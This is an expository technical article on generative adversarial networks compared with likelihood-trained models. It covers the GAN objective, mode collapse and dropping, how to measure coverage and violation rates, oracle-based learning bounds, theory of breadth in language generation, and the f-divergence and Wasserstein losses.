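# Mode coverage and prohibited outputs in generative adversarial networks, compared with likelihood-trained models

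## What a GAN is and how likelihood training differs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that learns from examples, most often images, to produce new ones of the same kind. One neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into samples, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell these samples from real examples. The generator learns from the discriminator's judgements. The usual approach, likelihood training, fits a model by making the training data as probable as possible under it, but for many models nobody can compute those probabilities exactly. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced GANs as a way to train a model without computing them.

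People who build or evaluate such a generator usually want it to be able to produce every kind of case in the data, including rare ones, and not to produce outputs that are invalid, harmful or private. The training method affects how well it meets both requirements.

### The two networks and a round of training

The training examples come from some data distribution, p. We have no formula for p when the data are, for example, photographs of faces; the training set is a finite sample from it. The generator, G, takes a random vector z, called the latent input, which usually comes from a Gaussian distribution. This vector can be much smaller than the image. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) gives 64 numbers as an example. In the basic design G has no other source of randomness, so the same z always gives the same image. Drawing z repeatedly and passing it through G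 defines a distribution over outputs, q. Training aims to make q equal to p.

The discriminator, D, takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data. One round of training in Goodfellow and colleagues' algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of latent inputs, pass them through G, and draw an equally large batch of real examples.
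2. Change the weights of D slightly, in the direction that raises its output on the real examples and lowers it on the generated ones.
3. Draw a fresh batch of latent inputs. Holding D fixed, pass the new samples through it and work backwards through both networks to find how each weight of G affects the score. Change the weights of G slightly so that the score rises.

The algorithm permits several discriminator updates for each generator update. In their experiments Goodfellow and colleagues used one, the cheapest option.

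Only the discriminator is trained directly on real images. The generator receives only a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to its output would raise the discriminator's score. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be a statistical advantage, because parts of the training images are not copied directly into the generator's weights. This does not guarantee privacy, because a generator that reproduced exactly the examples in a finite training set, in the right proportions, would reach the ideal value of the objective.

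### The objective and the optimal discriminator

The two networks work on one quantity, which D's updates raise and G's updates lower:

V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real examples x drawn from p, and the second is over latent inputs z. This is a minimax objective because one network minimises what the other maximises.

To see what it measures, fix the generator and look for the best possible discriminator. Since G(z) has distribution q, the objective is an integral over all possible outputs x:

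V = ∫ [p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx

If D may take any value at any x, each x can be treated separately. Write a for p(x), b for q(x) and y for D(x). The derivative of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which equals zero at y = a/(a + b). The function is concave, so this is its maximum, and the optimal discriminator is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

A well-trained discriminator therefore estimates how common an output is in the data relative to how often the generator makes it. If some kind of image is nine times as common in the data as in the generator's output, the ideal score is 0.9. The ideal score is 0.5 if the two frequencies match and 0 if the output never occurs in the data. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) identifies this ratio estimate as the key approximation that separates GANs from other generative models.

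The next step is to put the optimal discriminator back into the objective and ask what is left for the generator to minimise. This takes one definition. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q) is the average, over x drawn from p, of log(p(x)/q(x)). It is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions agree, and its value depends on their order. Let m be the even mixture (p + q)/2. Then p/(p + q) is half of p/m, and q/(p + q) is half of q/m. Each of the two averages contributes −log 2 from the half, plus a KL divergence from m:

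V = −log 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p, q)

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the mean of those two KL terms. It is symmetric and ranges from 0, when p and q are identical, to log 2, when they don't overlap. The ideal generator brings it to 0, so in theory a GAN reproduces the data distribution exactly, with every kind of case at its proper frequency.

The proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and that training can adjust q directly at each point. Real training does not meet these assumptions. It changes the weights of a network of limited size, and a change that improves q in one region may make it worse in another. Goodfellow says that the convergence result does not apply to this situation, and at the time he knew of no theoretical argument that GANs with real networks should converge, or that they should not.

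### The non-saturating loss

The original generator loss also gives the weakest training signal for the worst samples. This is a problem early in training, when the samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, so D(G(z)) is close to 0. D usually computes a raw score s and maps it to the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is then −D, so a sample that the discriminator rates at 0.001 gives a training signal of strength 0.001.

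Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014. The generator minimises −log D(G(z)) instead, while the discriminator's loss stays the same. The slope with respect to s is now −(1 − D), so its magnitude for the same sample is 0.999, about a thousand times larger than before. Researchers call this the non-saturating loss because its gradient doesn't vanish on rejected samples.

The non-saturating loss has the same fixed point as the original loss, but Goodfellow calls its motivation heuristic. The two networks no longer optimize the same quantity, so the Jensen-Shannon derivation does not describe the generator's behavior under this loss. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) note in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that the StyleGAN series of image generators used this loss with an added penalty on the discriminator's gradient. Li, You and Huang (2026) still use it to train a text-to-image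 generator in *ROAD*.

### Maximum likelihood and its model families

Maximum likelihood is the older principle. The likelihood of a training set is the probability that the model assigns to it, which is the product of q(x) over all the examples. Training adjusts the model to maximize this product or, more conveniently, the sum of the logarithms of q(x). Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising q at the training examples lowers it elsewhere.

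Likelihood training also minimises a divergence, the forward KL, written KL(p‖q). This equals the average of log p(x) minus the average of log q(x), both over x drawn from p. The first average does not depend on the model, so maximising the second minimises the divergence. A GAN with the original loss and an ideal discriminator instead minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which penalises a missed case differently.

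Metz, Poole and colleagues observed in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) that most deep generative models maximise either the log-likelihood or a lower bound on it.

An autoregressive model splits a sample into a sequence of elements, such as pixels or words, and predicts each element from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the exact likelihood, but the model has to generate samples one element at a time.

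A normalising flow passes a simple random vector through an invertible function. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact probability of any output, but the latent input must have as many dimensions as the output for the function to be invertible.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also turns a latent input into a sample, but the function doesn't have to be invertible. The probability of an output is then an integral over all latent inputs that could have produced it. Computing this integral generally takes too much computation, so training raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead. Goodfellow points out that the gap between the bound and the likelihood can cause the model to learn the wrong distribution, even with perfect optimisation and unlimited data.

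A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to data. To generate a sample, it starts from random noise and removes the noise over many steps. Its training objective also comes from a lower bound on the log-likelihood, though the usual version weights the terms differently than the bound does.

In 2026 GANs are competitive among generators that make an image in a single pass, but they are not the best. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) reached a Fréchet Inception distance of 1.56 with a GAN in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*. This distance measures the gap between the feature statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29 for a one-step generator of another type, and the best multi-step diffusion model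 in Hyun, Lee and Heo's comparison scored 1.13. Adversarial losses are also used to compress diffusion models into one-step generators, as Li and colleagues do.

### Samples without probabilities

The GAN remains a useful reference case because it gives so little direct information about its output distribution q. Goodfellow and colleagues listed the lack of an explicit representation of q among its main disadvantages. Users can draw as many samples as they like, but they cannot compute the probability the model assigns to a given image. They have to estimate any property of q from samples, including how much of the data it covers and how often it yields a prohibited output.

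In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues faced this problem when comparing their model with others. They placed a small Gaussian bump on each generated sample, used the sum of the bumps as an estimate of q, and measured how probable the test data were under that estimate. They acknowledged that the method has fairly high variance and does not perform well in high-dimensional spaces, such as those of images.

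Checks that need only samples work on any generator, so those used for GANs can also be used for likelihood-trained models. Likelihoods do not remove the need for these checks. A VAE gives only a bound on the probability of an image. Some other models give an exact q(x), but only for one image at a time, and the chance of a prohibited output is the total over every prohibited image, including those nobody has thought to check.

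### Modes, mode dropping and mode collapse

Here, a mode is a distinct group of similar cases in the data, such as one digit among handwritten numerals. In the standard toy example, the data are points in the plane that form eight tight, round clusters evenly spaced on a circle, and each cluster is a mode. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) uses a circle of radius 2 and clusters with a standard deviation of 0.02. Neighbouring centres are then about 1.5 apart, more than seventy standard deviations, so the space between them is practically empty.

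Mode dropping occurs when a generator produces few or no points in some clusters of the data. If it misses one of eight equally common clusters entirely, an eighth of the data has no counterpart in its output, though every point it does produce may be flawless. In mode collapse, the output concentrates on one or a few clusters, or on nearly identical points. Goodfellow and colleagues called the extreme form, in which too many latent inputs lead to the same output, "the Helvetica scenario". According to Goodfellow, complete collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may produce many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog.

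Metz and colleagues trained a standard GAN on the ring. At any moment the generator put significant probability on only one cluster, and as training went on it moved around the ring from cluster to cluster without settling. They attribute this to the generator's update. Against a fixed discriminator, the best output is the single point with the highest score, so each update pulls the samples towards it. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, the highest score shifts to another cluster, and the samples move there.

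Papers often use "mode dropping" and "mode collapse" interchangeably, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge doing, but a generator can drop many modes without collapsing. They trained small networks on images that each combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. With the classic GAN loss and gradient penalties on both real and generated samples, training was stable and the generator produced 693 of the combinations. Its output would look varied to a casual observer, but 307 combinations were missing.

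Looking at samples is a poor way to notice dropped modes. Metz and colleagues point out that human inspection cannot account for them once the data contain more modes than the viewer has samples. They add that dropping modes generally makes the samples look better, because the generator can spend more of its capacity on the most common and typical cases.

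## Stating what must be covered and what must not be produced

To test a generator against the two requirements, its developers need to measure its coverage and its violation rate. Coverage is p(S), the probability that a new example from the data distribution falls in S, the set of outputs the generator can produce. Nobody can list S for images, so in practice people count modes. Huang and colleagues' generator produced 693 of 1,000 equally common combinations of digits, a coverage of 69.3%. The violation rate is q(B), the probability that a generated sample falls in the prohibited set B.

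A validity oracle takes one output and returns whether it belongs to B, the set of prohibited outputs, but gives no general description of B. Sometimes a program can serve as the oracle. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, suggest using a compiler to judge formulas written in the typesetting language LaTeX. In other cases a person or a trained classifier has to judge.

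Developers also have to decide how to handle prohibited material in the training data. If 0.2% of the data is prohibited, a generator that matches the data distribution p perfectly has a violation rate of 0.2%. When the required rate is zero, the target is therefore p with the prohibited part removed and the rest rescaled to total 1, and coverage should count only the permitted data.

### Coverage and violations vary independently

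A generator that always returns the same valid photograph has a violation rate of zero but almost no coverage. One that draws from the data distribution half the time and otherwise returns invalid noise has full coverage but a violation rate of 50%. *PacGAN* (2017) defines the first failure, mode collapse, as some set of outputs having high probability in the data and low probability under the generator. It defines the second, mode augmentation, as some set having low probability in the data and high probability under the generator.

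The total variation distance between p and q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set, bounds both failures. If it is at most ε, the generator misses at most a share ε of the data, and its violation rate is at most p(B) + ε. For this reason, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, adopt a small total variation distance as their learning goal. A small distance still gives rare cases little protection, because a distance of 1% allows a generator to omit a mode that makes up 0.5% of the data.

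Molecule generators can do well on one of the two quantities and poorly on the other, which is measurable because chemistry software can check whether a molecule is valid. In *MolGAN*, De Cao and Kipf (2018) compared their GAN with several variational autoencoders on a database of about 134,000 small molecules. Validity is the share of generated molecules that are chemically possible, and uniqueness is the share of the valid ones that are distinct. MolGAN scored 98.1% on validity and 10.4% on uniqueness, while CharacterVAE scored 10.3% and 67.5%. Two other autoencoders had similar validity (60.2% and 55.7%) but very different uniqueness (9.3% and 76.0%).

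De Cao and Kipf also rewarded MolGAN directly for valid molecules, so its validity does not come from adversarial training alone. Uniqueness measures variety rather than coverage of the database, and it tends to fall as the number of valid samples grows. In 10,000 samples, MolGAN produced roughly 1,020 distinct valid molecules and CharacterVAE roughly 700, although CharacterVAE had a much higher uniqueness score. The tension between validity and uniqueness persists in newer systems. *Conditional GraphGANFed* (2026) describes a molecule GAN that raised uniqueness from 0.9% to 100% in a setting where an earlier version had collapsed, but with much lower validity.

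### Why mode collapse is no safeguard

It might seem that a generator with few modes is at least less likely to produce something prohibited. Suppose the data have 1,000 equally common modes, two of them prohibited, so that p(B) is 0.2%. A collapsed generator keeps 100 modes, chosen at random, and produces each of them equally often. The chance that it keeps neither prohibited mode is

(900/1000) × (899/999) ≈ 0.81.

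The collapsed generator has an 18% chance of keeping exactly one prohibited mode. Each surviving mode now makes up 1% of the output, so the violation rate in that case is 1%, five times the rate in the data. The generator also has a 1% chance of keeping both prohibited modes, which gives a violation rate of 2%. The average over all outcomes is 0.2%, the same as in the data. Collapse therefore leaves the expected violation rate unchanged but cuts coverage to 10%.

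The distribution of violations changes. Most such generators never produce a prohibited output, while about one in five produces them at least five times as often as they occur in the data. Finding no violations in one trained generator therefore gives little assurance about the next, since a second training run may keep a different hundred modes. The modes can also change within a single run. Metz and colleagues watched a GAN move from cluster to cluster during training, so a version saved later may produce modes that the tested version did not.

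Real generators tend to keep common and typical cases rather than drop modes at random. A rare prohibited mode is therefore more likely to disappear than in this example, but so are rare cases that the developers wanted, and a prohibited mode that is common or easy to draw is more likely to survive. The protection is also weak when a generator loses only a moderate number of modes. One that keeps 693 of the 1,000 modes at random has only a 9% chance of missing both prohibited ones.

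### Four kinds of prohibited output

Whether adversarial training discourages a prohibited output depends on how common that output is in the training data, because the ideal discriminator compares only how often the output appears there and in the generator's samples.

An ideal discriminator gives a score of 0 to invalid outputs that are absent from the data, such as a molecule with impossible bonds, so training pushes the generator away from them. Real discriminators are less exact. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained GANs on images that each showed exactly six coloured dots, and the generated images had anywhere from four to nine. In another test, every training image showed a disc that was either 30% or 40% red, but the most common generated disc was 35% red, which never occurred in training. Variational autoencoders made the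 same kinds of error, so the problem is not specific to adversarial training.

Adversarial training does not remove unwanted material that is present in the data. If the generator produces a prohibited image as often as it appears in the data, the image scores 0.5, like any other well-reproduced image. If the generator produces it less often than that, the score rises above 0.5 and training pushes the generator to produce more of it, which directly conflicts with the requirement to exclude it.

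**Unseen combinations of familiar features** are harder to classify. A training set may contain red cubes, red spheres and yellow spheres but no yellow cubes. Perhaps yellow cubes are impossible, or the sample was too small to include one. A discriminator could learn to reject them, but the training set doesn't show which explanation is right. Zhao and colleagues trained models on images of three handwritten digits, using between 10 and 160 of the 1,000 possible combinations. With 10 or 20, the models reproduced the training combinations almost exactly. With around 100, they still covered nearly all of the training combinations but also produced a significant number of new ones. On a similar dataset of coloured discs, networks of 3 million and 24 million parameters gave almost identical results, and halving or doubling the amount of data made no difference. Novel combinations are useful for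 variety but a problem when some combinations are prohibited, and high coverage doesn't show whether a model produces prohibited ones.

**Copies of training records** are prohibited when the data are private. A copied face or medical scan is otherwise a valid output, and the discriminator is trained to accept it as real. Whether an output belongs to this part of B depends on the training set, so a list of forbidden content cannot define this part in advance.

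An ideal discriminator discourages invalid outputs that are absent from the training data, but it may or may not reject a new combination of features. To prevent the generator from reproducing unwanted training material or copying individual records, developers need information from outside the adversarial game.

### Learning with a validity oracle

Hanneke and colleagues asked how much of that information a learner needs. Their learner has a fixed class Q of candidate models. It can draw examples from p and query a validity oracle about any output, including outputs that never occur in the data. They assume that the training data contain no invalid examples, or that the learner has first removed them.

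They measure coverage through a loss, which is the average over the data of a penalty that grows as q(x) falls. One choice is min(M, log 1/q(x)), the standard log-loss with a cap at M. Without the cap, a model that gives zero probability to a single training example has infinite loss. With it, the learner can afford to leave out an outlier. The learner must return a model q̂ that satisfies two conditions:

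Loss(q̂) ≤ (lowest loss of any fully valid model in Q) + ε₁, and q̂(B) ≤ ε₂.

Their simplest illustration uses models that are uniform over a rectangle. The valid outputs form an L made of two 10-by-1 strips that share a unit square at the corner, and the data are uniform over this L, which has an area of 19. The maximum-likelihood rectangle is the smallest one that contains every example. With plenty of data, it is close to the full 10-by-10 square, which has complete coverage and a violation rate of 81%. The best valid rectangle is a single strip, with a violation rate of zero and coverage of 10/19, or about 53%.

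More data would not help, because the same data could have arisen if the whole square were valid. Only the oracle can distinguish the two cases. Hanneke and colleagues note that GANs have the same limits as any other model trained without an oracle. A discriminator's labels record whether an image is real or generated, not whether it is permitted. In the L-shaped example, an ideal GAN would select the strip over the square, since the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the data is about 0.20 for the strip and 0.43 for the square. But it would also select the strip if the whole square were valid.

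#### The exponential lower bound

The problem can be hard even with an oracle. A learner is called proper if it must return a model from the class Q. Suppose each model in Q outputs 0 half the time and a positive number i the other half, with a different i for each model. Suppose also that the data consist only of zeros and that exactly one positive number is valid. A proper learner has to find that number by trial and error, because the data contain no information about which one it is.

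Hanneke and colleagues prove that the same difficulty arises for uniform distributions over boxes in d dimensions. Each output is a list of d zeros and ones, and each training example has a single 1. An output is valid if it has fewer than d/6 ones or if all its ones lie in a hidden set of d/3 positions. The best valid box allows ones exactly in the hidden positions and covers a third of the data. Any box that does about as well must allow ones in at least d/3 positions, and if any of these lies outside the hidden set, more than a quarter of the box's samples are invalid. The learner therefore has to find the hidden set.

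The training examples give no information about the hidden set, because every position appears equally often. Queries with fewer than d/6 ones always return valid, and queries with more than d/3 always return invalid. To show that the remaining queries are not much more informative, Hanneke and colleagues construct a collection of about e^(d/216) possible hidden sets, any two of which share fewer than d/6 positions. Each query can rule out at most one of these sets, so the number of queries needed grows exponentially with d. At d = 10,000, the collection has about 10²⁰ members.

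#### The polynomial algorithm

The bound disappears if the learner may return a model outside Q. In the example with zeros, it can simply output 0 every time. The general algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit the model in Q that has the lowest loss on the data and gives zero probability to every output already known to be invalid.
2. Draw samples from this model and ask the oracle about each. If all are valid, return the model.
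3. Otherwise add the invalid samples to the list and fit again.
4. If no model has passed after a set number of rounds, pick one of the fitted models at random. Draw a sample from it, and release the sample only if some model from a later round could also have produced it. Otherwise output a fixed valid example.

The filter in step 4 removes most violations because later models have been checked against more oracle answers. It reduces coverage only slightly because each data point is covered for the last time in only one round, and a randomly picked round is unlikely to be that one. The number of queries is proportional to M² log|Q| / (ε₁²ε₂), where |Q| is the number of candidate models. Halving the permitted violation rate ε₂ therefore doubles the number of queries, and halving the permitted excess loss ε₁ quadruples it.

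This algorithm does not work with GANs as it stands, because GANs provide neither q(x), which the fitting step needs to compute the loss, nor a test of whether a given model could have produced a given output, which the filter needs. Practical methods that train on negative examples also feed invalid samples back into training, but they lack its guarantee.

Enforcing a rule on a model that has already been trained can also take a lot of computation. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) constructs a case where, without a verifier that can check partial sequences, finding a sequence of D symbols that satisfies a very simple constraint takes at least 2^(D−1) calls to the model on average.

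### When log-loss is enough

The lower bound concerns the worst case. In *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) identify a setting in which the learner needs no oracle. They assume that all the training data are valid and that Q contains the true data distribution p. The learner then picks the model with the lowest uncapped log-loss on the data, which is ordinary maximum likelihood.

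The reason is that invalid outputs waste probability. A model with a violation rate above ε₂ has less than 1 − ε₂ left for the region where the data lie. Compare its likelihood on n examples with that of the true distribution. The expected ratio is at most (1 − ε₂)ⁿ, so the chance that the bad model looks at least as good as the true one is no more than about e^(−nε₂). Allowing for every model in Q, the learner avoids all the bad ones with probability 1 − δ once

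n ≥ (log|Q| + log(1/δ)) / ε₂.

With a million candidate models, a permitted violation rate of 0.1% and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 18,400 examples. Rittler and Chaudhuri also prove that no proper learner can improve on the 1/ε₂ dependence in general.

The L-shaped example violates the assumption about Q, because no rectangle matches the data. Unwanted material in the training set violates the other assumption, and a model that fits such data well will reproduce that material. The bound is also uninformative for large networks, because the number of candidate models is so large. A network with 100 million 16-bit weights has log|Q| of about 1.1 billion, so the formula would require about a trillion examples. The argument compares likelihoods, so it gives no guarantee for a GAN.

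Rittler and Chaudhuri show that when p does not lie in Q, a simple enough boundary between valid and invalid outputs still reduces the number of queries. The learner fits a model, learns the boundary from the oracle's answers, and then restricts the model to the valid side. If the models that fit well already produce valid outputs a fair share of the time, the number of queries is roughly D/ε₂, where D is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the boundary can be.

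### Breadth against validity in language generation

The most developed theory of the conflict between coverage and validity concerns text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan set up the problem in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). A language here is any infinite set of valid strings. The true language K is one of a known list of candidates, and the algorithm receives strings from K one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary. After each one, it must output a string it has not yet received. It succeeds if, after some finite time, all its outputs belong to K.

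For every countable list of candidate languages, some algorithm succeeds. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that this algorithm repeatedly moves to more restrictive candidates, which ensures valid output but may limit that output to a very narrow part of K.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether this narrowing is avoidable. Drawing on mode collapse in GANs, they define breadth as the generator's ability, given enough training data, to produce every string of K that was not in its training set. They also require consistency, meaning that the generator can produce nothing else. In their setting, the training examples are independent random draws.

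For example, suppose one candidate is the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each j, another candidate contains the numbers up to j and all powers of two. Any finite number of examples will fit both the full set and some candidate with a large j. A generator that outputs large numbers other than powers of two may therefore be wrong, but one that never outputs them may miss almost everything it should cover.

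Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no generator can have both breadth and consistency for any collection that is not "identifiable in the limit", which means that no algorithm can always work out from examples alone which candidate is the true one. Most collections of interest are of this kind. The proof assumes that a program can decide whether the generator is able to produce a given string, which holds for any model that writes one token at a time. If a generator had both properties, a program could then identify K by comparing what the generator can produce with each candidate. If the learner also gets negative examples, which are strings labelled as outside K, a generator can have both properties for every countable collection.

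The theorem does not apply directly to an image GAN, because the GAN's fixed resolution allows only a finite number of outputs. In both the theorem and the L-shaped example, the problem arises because positive examples do not show where the valid region ends.

The impossibility also depends on requiring the algorithm to output every unseen string. A weaker measure of breadth is density, the fraction of K that the algorithm eventually outputs, with all strings taken in a fixed order. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that an algorithm can reach a density of 1/2 for every countable collection while remaining valid in the limit. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can use up half the strings by showing them as examples. Because density is an average, it can hide the large gaps that validity still forces in some stretches of the language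 in the worst case, much as a good overall coverage figure can hide a missing mode.

Time limits bring the conflict back. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) give each string a deadline that depends on its place in the order and count only strings that appear in time. They prove that for some collections, any generator that eventually stops making errors has a guaranteed density of zero, however generous the deadlines. In the example with whole numbers, the adversary can show data that fit a small candidate until many deadlines have passed. A generator can again reach a guaranteed density of 1/2 if it may keep making occasional errors for ever, at a rate that shrinks towards zero. This requires deadlines that grow faster than linearly with a string's position.

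Tolerating more errors does not always allow more breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) define the hallucination rate as the long-run fraction of steps at which the output is wrong. Countable collections can be generated with only finitely many errors, so the paper's separation results concern uncountable collections. For any density α up to 1/2 and any rate β above zero, they construct a collection that an algorithm can generate with density α at rate β. No algorithm can reach a higher density on that collection at any hallucination rate, and none can achieve a rate below β even if it gives up breadth entirely.

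Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that an algorithm can have a low hallucination rate even when a large share of its distinct outputs are wrong, if it repeats its correct strings often. The same is true of the violation rate q(B), because it counts samples rather than distinct outputs. For example, a collapsed generator might return one of ten permitted images 99.9% of the time and one of thousands of prohibited images the other 0.1%. Its violation rate would be 0.1%, although nearly all of its distinct outputs would be prohibited.

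## Choosing the loss: what it costs to miss data or produce prohibited outputs

Every standard GAN loss is lowest when the output distribution q equals the data distribution p, so the choice of loss matters only when the generator is imperfect. The losses then differ in how heavily they penalize missing part of the data and producing outputs that never occur in the data.

### f-divergences and two faulty generators

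Most GAN losses correspond to an f-divergence. An f-divergence takes the ratio u = p(x)/q(x) at each output, applies a function f to it, and averages the result over the generator's samples:

D_f(p, q) = E[f(p(x)/q(x))], with x drawn from q

The function f must be convex and equal zero at u = 1. Where q(x) is zero, the contribution is p(x) times the limit of f(u)/u as u grows.

Suppose the data consist of four equally common modes. A narrow generator produces three of them in equal shares and never the fourth. A leaky generator covers all four in equal shares, but a quarter of its output falls in a region where the data never occur. The table gives the penalty for each fault in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In the last row, m is the even mixture of p and q.

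| Divergence | f(u) | Narrow: a quarter of the data missing | Leaky: a quarter of the output misplaced | Ideal form of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(p‖q) | u log u | infinite | 0.288 | likelihood training |
| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p) | −log u | 0.288 | infinite | reverse-KL GAN |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | 0.096 | 0.096 | original GAN |
| Softened reverse KL, KL(m‖p) | ½(u + 1) log((u + 1)/(2u)) | 0.048 | infinite | non-saturating GAN |

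The narrow generator produces each of its three modes 4/3 as often as they occur in the data, so its reverse KL is log(4/3), or 0.288. Its forward KL is infinite because it is an average over the data, and q(x) = 0 for a quarter of them. For the leaky generator, the forward KL is 0.288 and the reverse KL is infinite.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares p and q with their average m, which is never less than half of either, so the divergence stays finite. For the narrow generator, KL(p‖m) is ¾ log(6/7) + ¼ log 2, or 0.058, and KL(q‖m) is log(8/7), or 0.134. Their mean is 0.096. The leaky generator swaps the roles of p and q, which leaves the mean unchanged. The original GAN's ideal loss therefore penalizes missing a quarter of the data exactly as much as a violation rate of 25%, although in most applications one of these errors is much worse than the other.

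The infinite values occur only when a probability is exactly zero. If the narrow generator produced its fourth mode once in a million samples, its forward KL would be 2.9 nats, even though the mode would be missing for practical purposes. Rare modes have little effect on the other divergences. Omitting a mode that makes up 0.5% of the data adds 0.005 nats to the reverse KL and 0.0017 nats to the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

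### Which GAN targets which divergence

A GAN can target any f-divergence, as Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) showed in *f-GAN*. Their discriminator gives each output a score T(x), and its training raises

E[T(x)] over the data − E[f\*(T(x))] over the generator's samples,

where f\*(t) is the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u. By this definition f(u) is at least ut − f\*(t) for every t. Setting u = p(x)/q(x) and t = T(x) and averaging over q shows that the expression never exceeds D_f(p, q). It reaches D_f when T(x) = f′(p(x)/q(x)). The discriminator's training therefore estimates the divergence from samples alone, and the generator's training lowers the estimate. One choice of f gives the original GAN. The least-squares GAN, another common variant, targets a form of the Pearson χ² divergence, as Li and Farnia (2023) note in *Mode-Seeking Divergences*.

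The non-saturating loss, −log D(G(z)), needs separate treatment because its generator and discriminator optimise different quantities. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) showed in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* that the generator update reduces KL(m‖p), which they call the softened reverse KL. With an optimal discriminator, −log D(x) equals log(m(x)/p(x)) + log 2. The derivative of KL(m‖p) with respect to q(x) is ½[log(m(x)/p(x)) + 1], which is the same apart from a constant and a factor of one half. Lowering −log D on the generator's samples therefore moves q downhill on KL(m‖p).

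They checked the result by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of two Gaussians. The original loss converged to a minimum of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while the non-saturating loss converged to a different point, a minimum of the softened reverse KL. The two losses share an optimum only when the generator can match the data distribution p exactly.

In the ideal case, the non-saturating loss, used by systems such as StyleGAN, gives a small penalty if the generator misses a quarter of the data but an infinite one if a quarter of its output falls where there is no data. Reverse KL behaves much the same way, and some methods that compress diffusion models into one-step generators minimise it directly.

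### From divergence to violation rate

If the training data never fall in the prohibited set B, a small forward KL guarantees a low violation rate. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so

−KL(p‖q) = E[log(q(x)/p(x))] ≤ log E[q(x)/p(x)] ≤ log(1 − q(B)),

with both averages over x drawn from p. The last step holds because the average of q(x)/p(x) is the total probability that q gives to the region where data occur, and that region lies outside B. Rearranging gives

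q(B) ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(p‖q)).

The leaky generator reaches this limit exactly, with a divergence of 0.288 nats and a violation rate of 25%. A divergence of 0.01 nats limits the violation rate to 1%, but 1 nat limits it only to 63%, and 5 nats to 99.3%. One bit is 0.693 nats, so a model that uses one more bit per image than the ideal code could produce prohibited images half the time. Likelihood models of even small photographs use thousands of bits per image. Guaranteeing a violation rate of at most 0.1% would require a divergence of about 0.001 nats.

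Developers also cannot check whether they have reached such a value, because the likelihood of test data gives only the part of the divergence that depends on q.

A Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.01 would limit the violation rate and the share of data missed to about 2.9% each. A finite reverse KL would imply a violation rate of exactly zero, but no finite number of samples can establish that the reverse KL is finite, because a generator could still have a violation rate too small to show up in the samples.

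None of these guarantees applies when the training data contain prohibited material. Every divergence in the table reaches its minimum at q = p, where the generator reproduces that material. If the material makes up 0.2% of the data, a generator that left it out and kept everything else in proportion would have an infinite forward KL, a reverse KL of 0.002 nats and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0007 nats. Reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon penalize the omission only slightly, but no loss of this kind makes it the optimum, so developers have to change the data or add something to the objective.

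### The Wasserstein distance

An f-divergence compares probabilities at each point and does not account for the distance between points. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives an example in which the data is spread evenly along a vertical line segment and the generator's output lies on a parallel segment at distance θ. Whenever θ is not zero, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite. Moving the generator's segment closer to the data changes none of these values until the two segments coincide, so they provide no useful gradient for training.

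The Wasserstein-1 distance does change. It is the least total cost of rearranging q into p, where moving an amount of probability costs that amount times the distance it travels:

W(p, q) = min E[‖x − y‖],

with the minimum over all ways of pairing samples x from p with samples y from q. In the example it equals |θ|, so it falls steadily as the generator approaches the data.

Nobody can search all pairings for images, but a theorem called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives the same distance in a form that a network can approximate. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) uses it as its objective:

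min over G, max over D, of E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

Here D, usually called a critic, gives each output an unbounded score instead of a probability. It must be 1-Lipschitz, which means the scores of any two outputs can differ by at most the distance between them. Arjovsky and colleagues imposed a limit of this kind by clipping each of the critic's weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 after every update, though they called this "a clearly terrible way" to do it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient.

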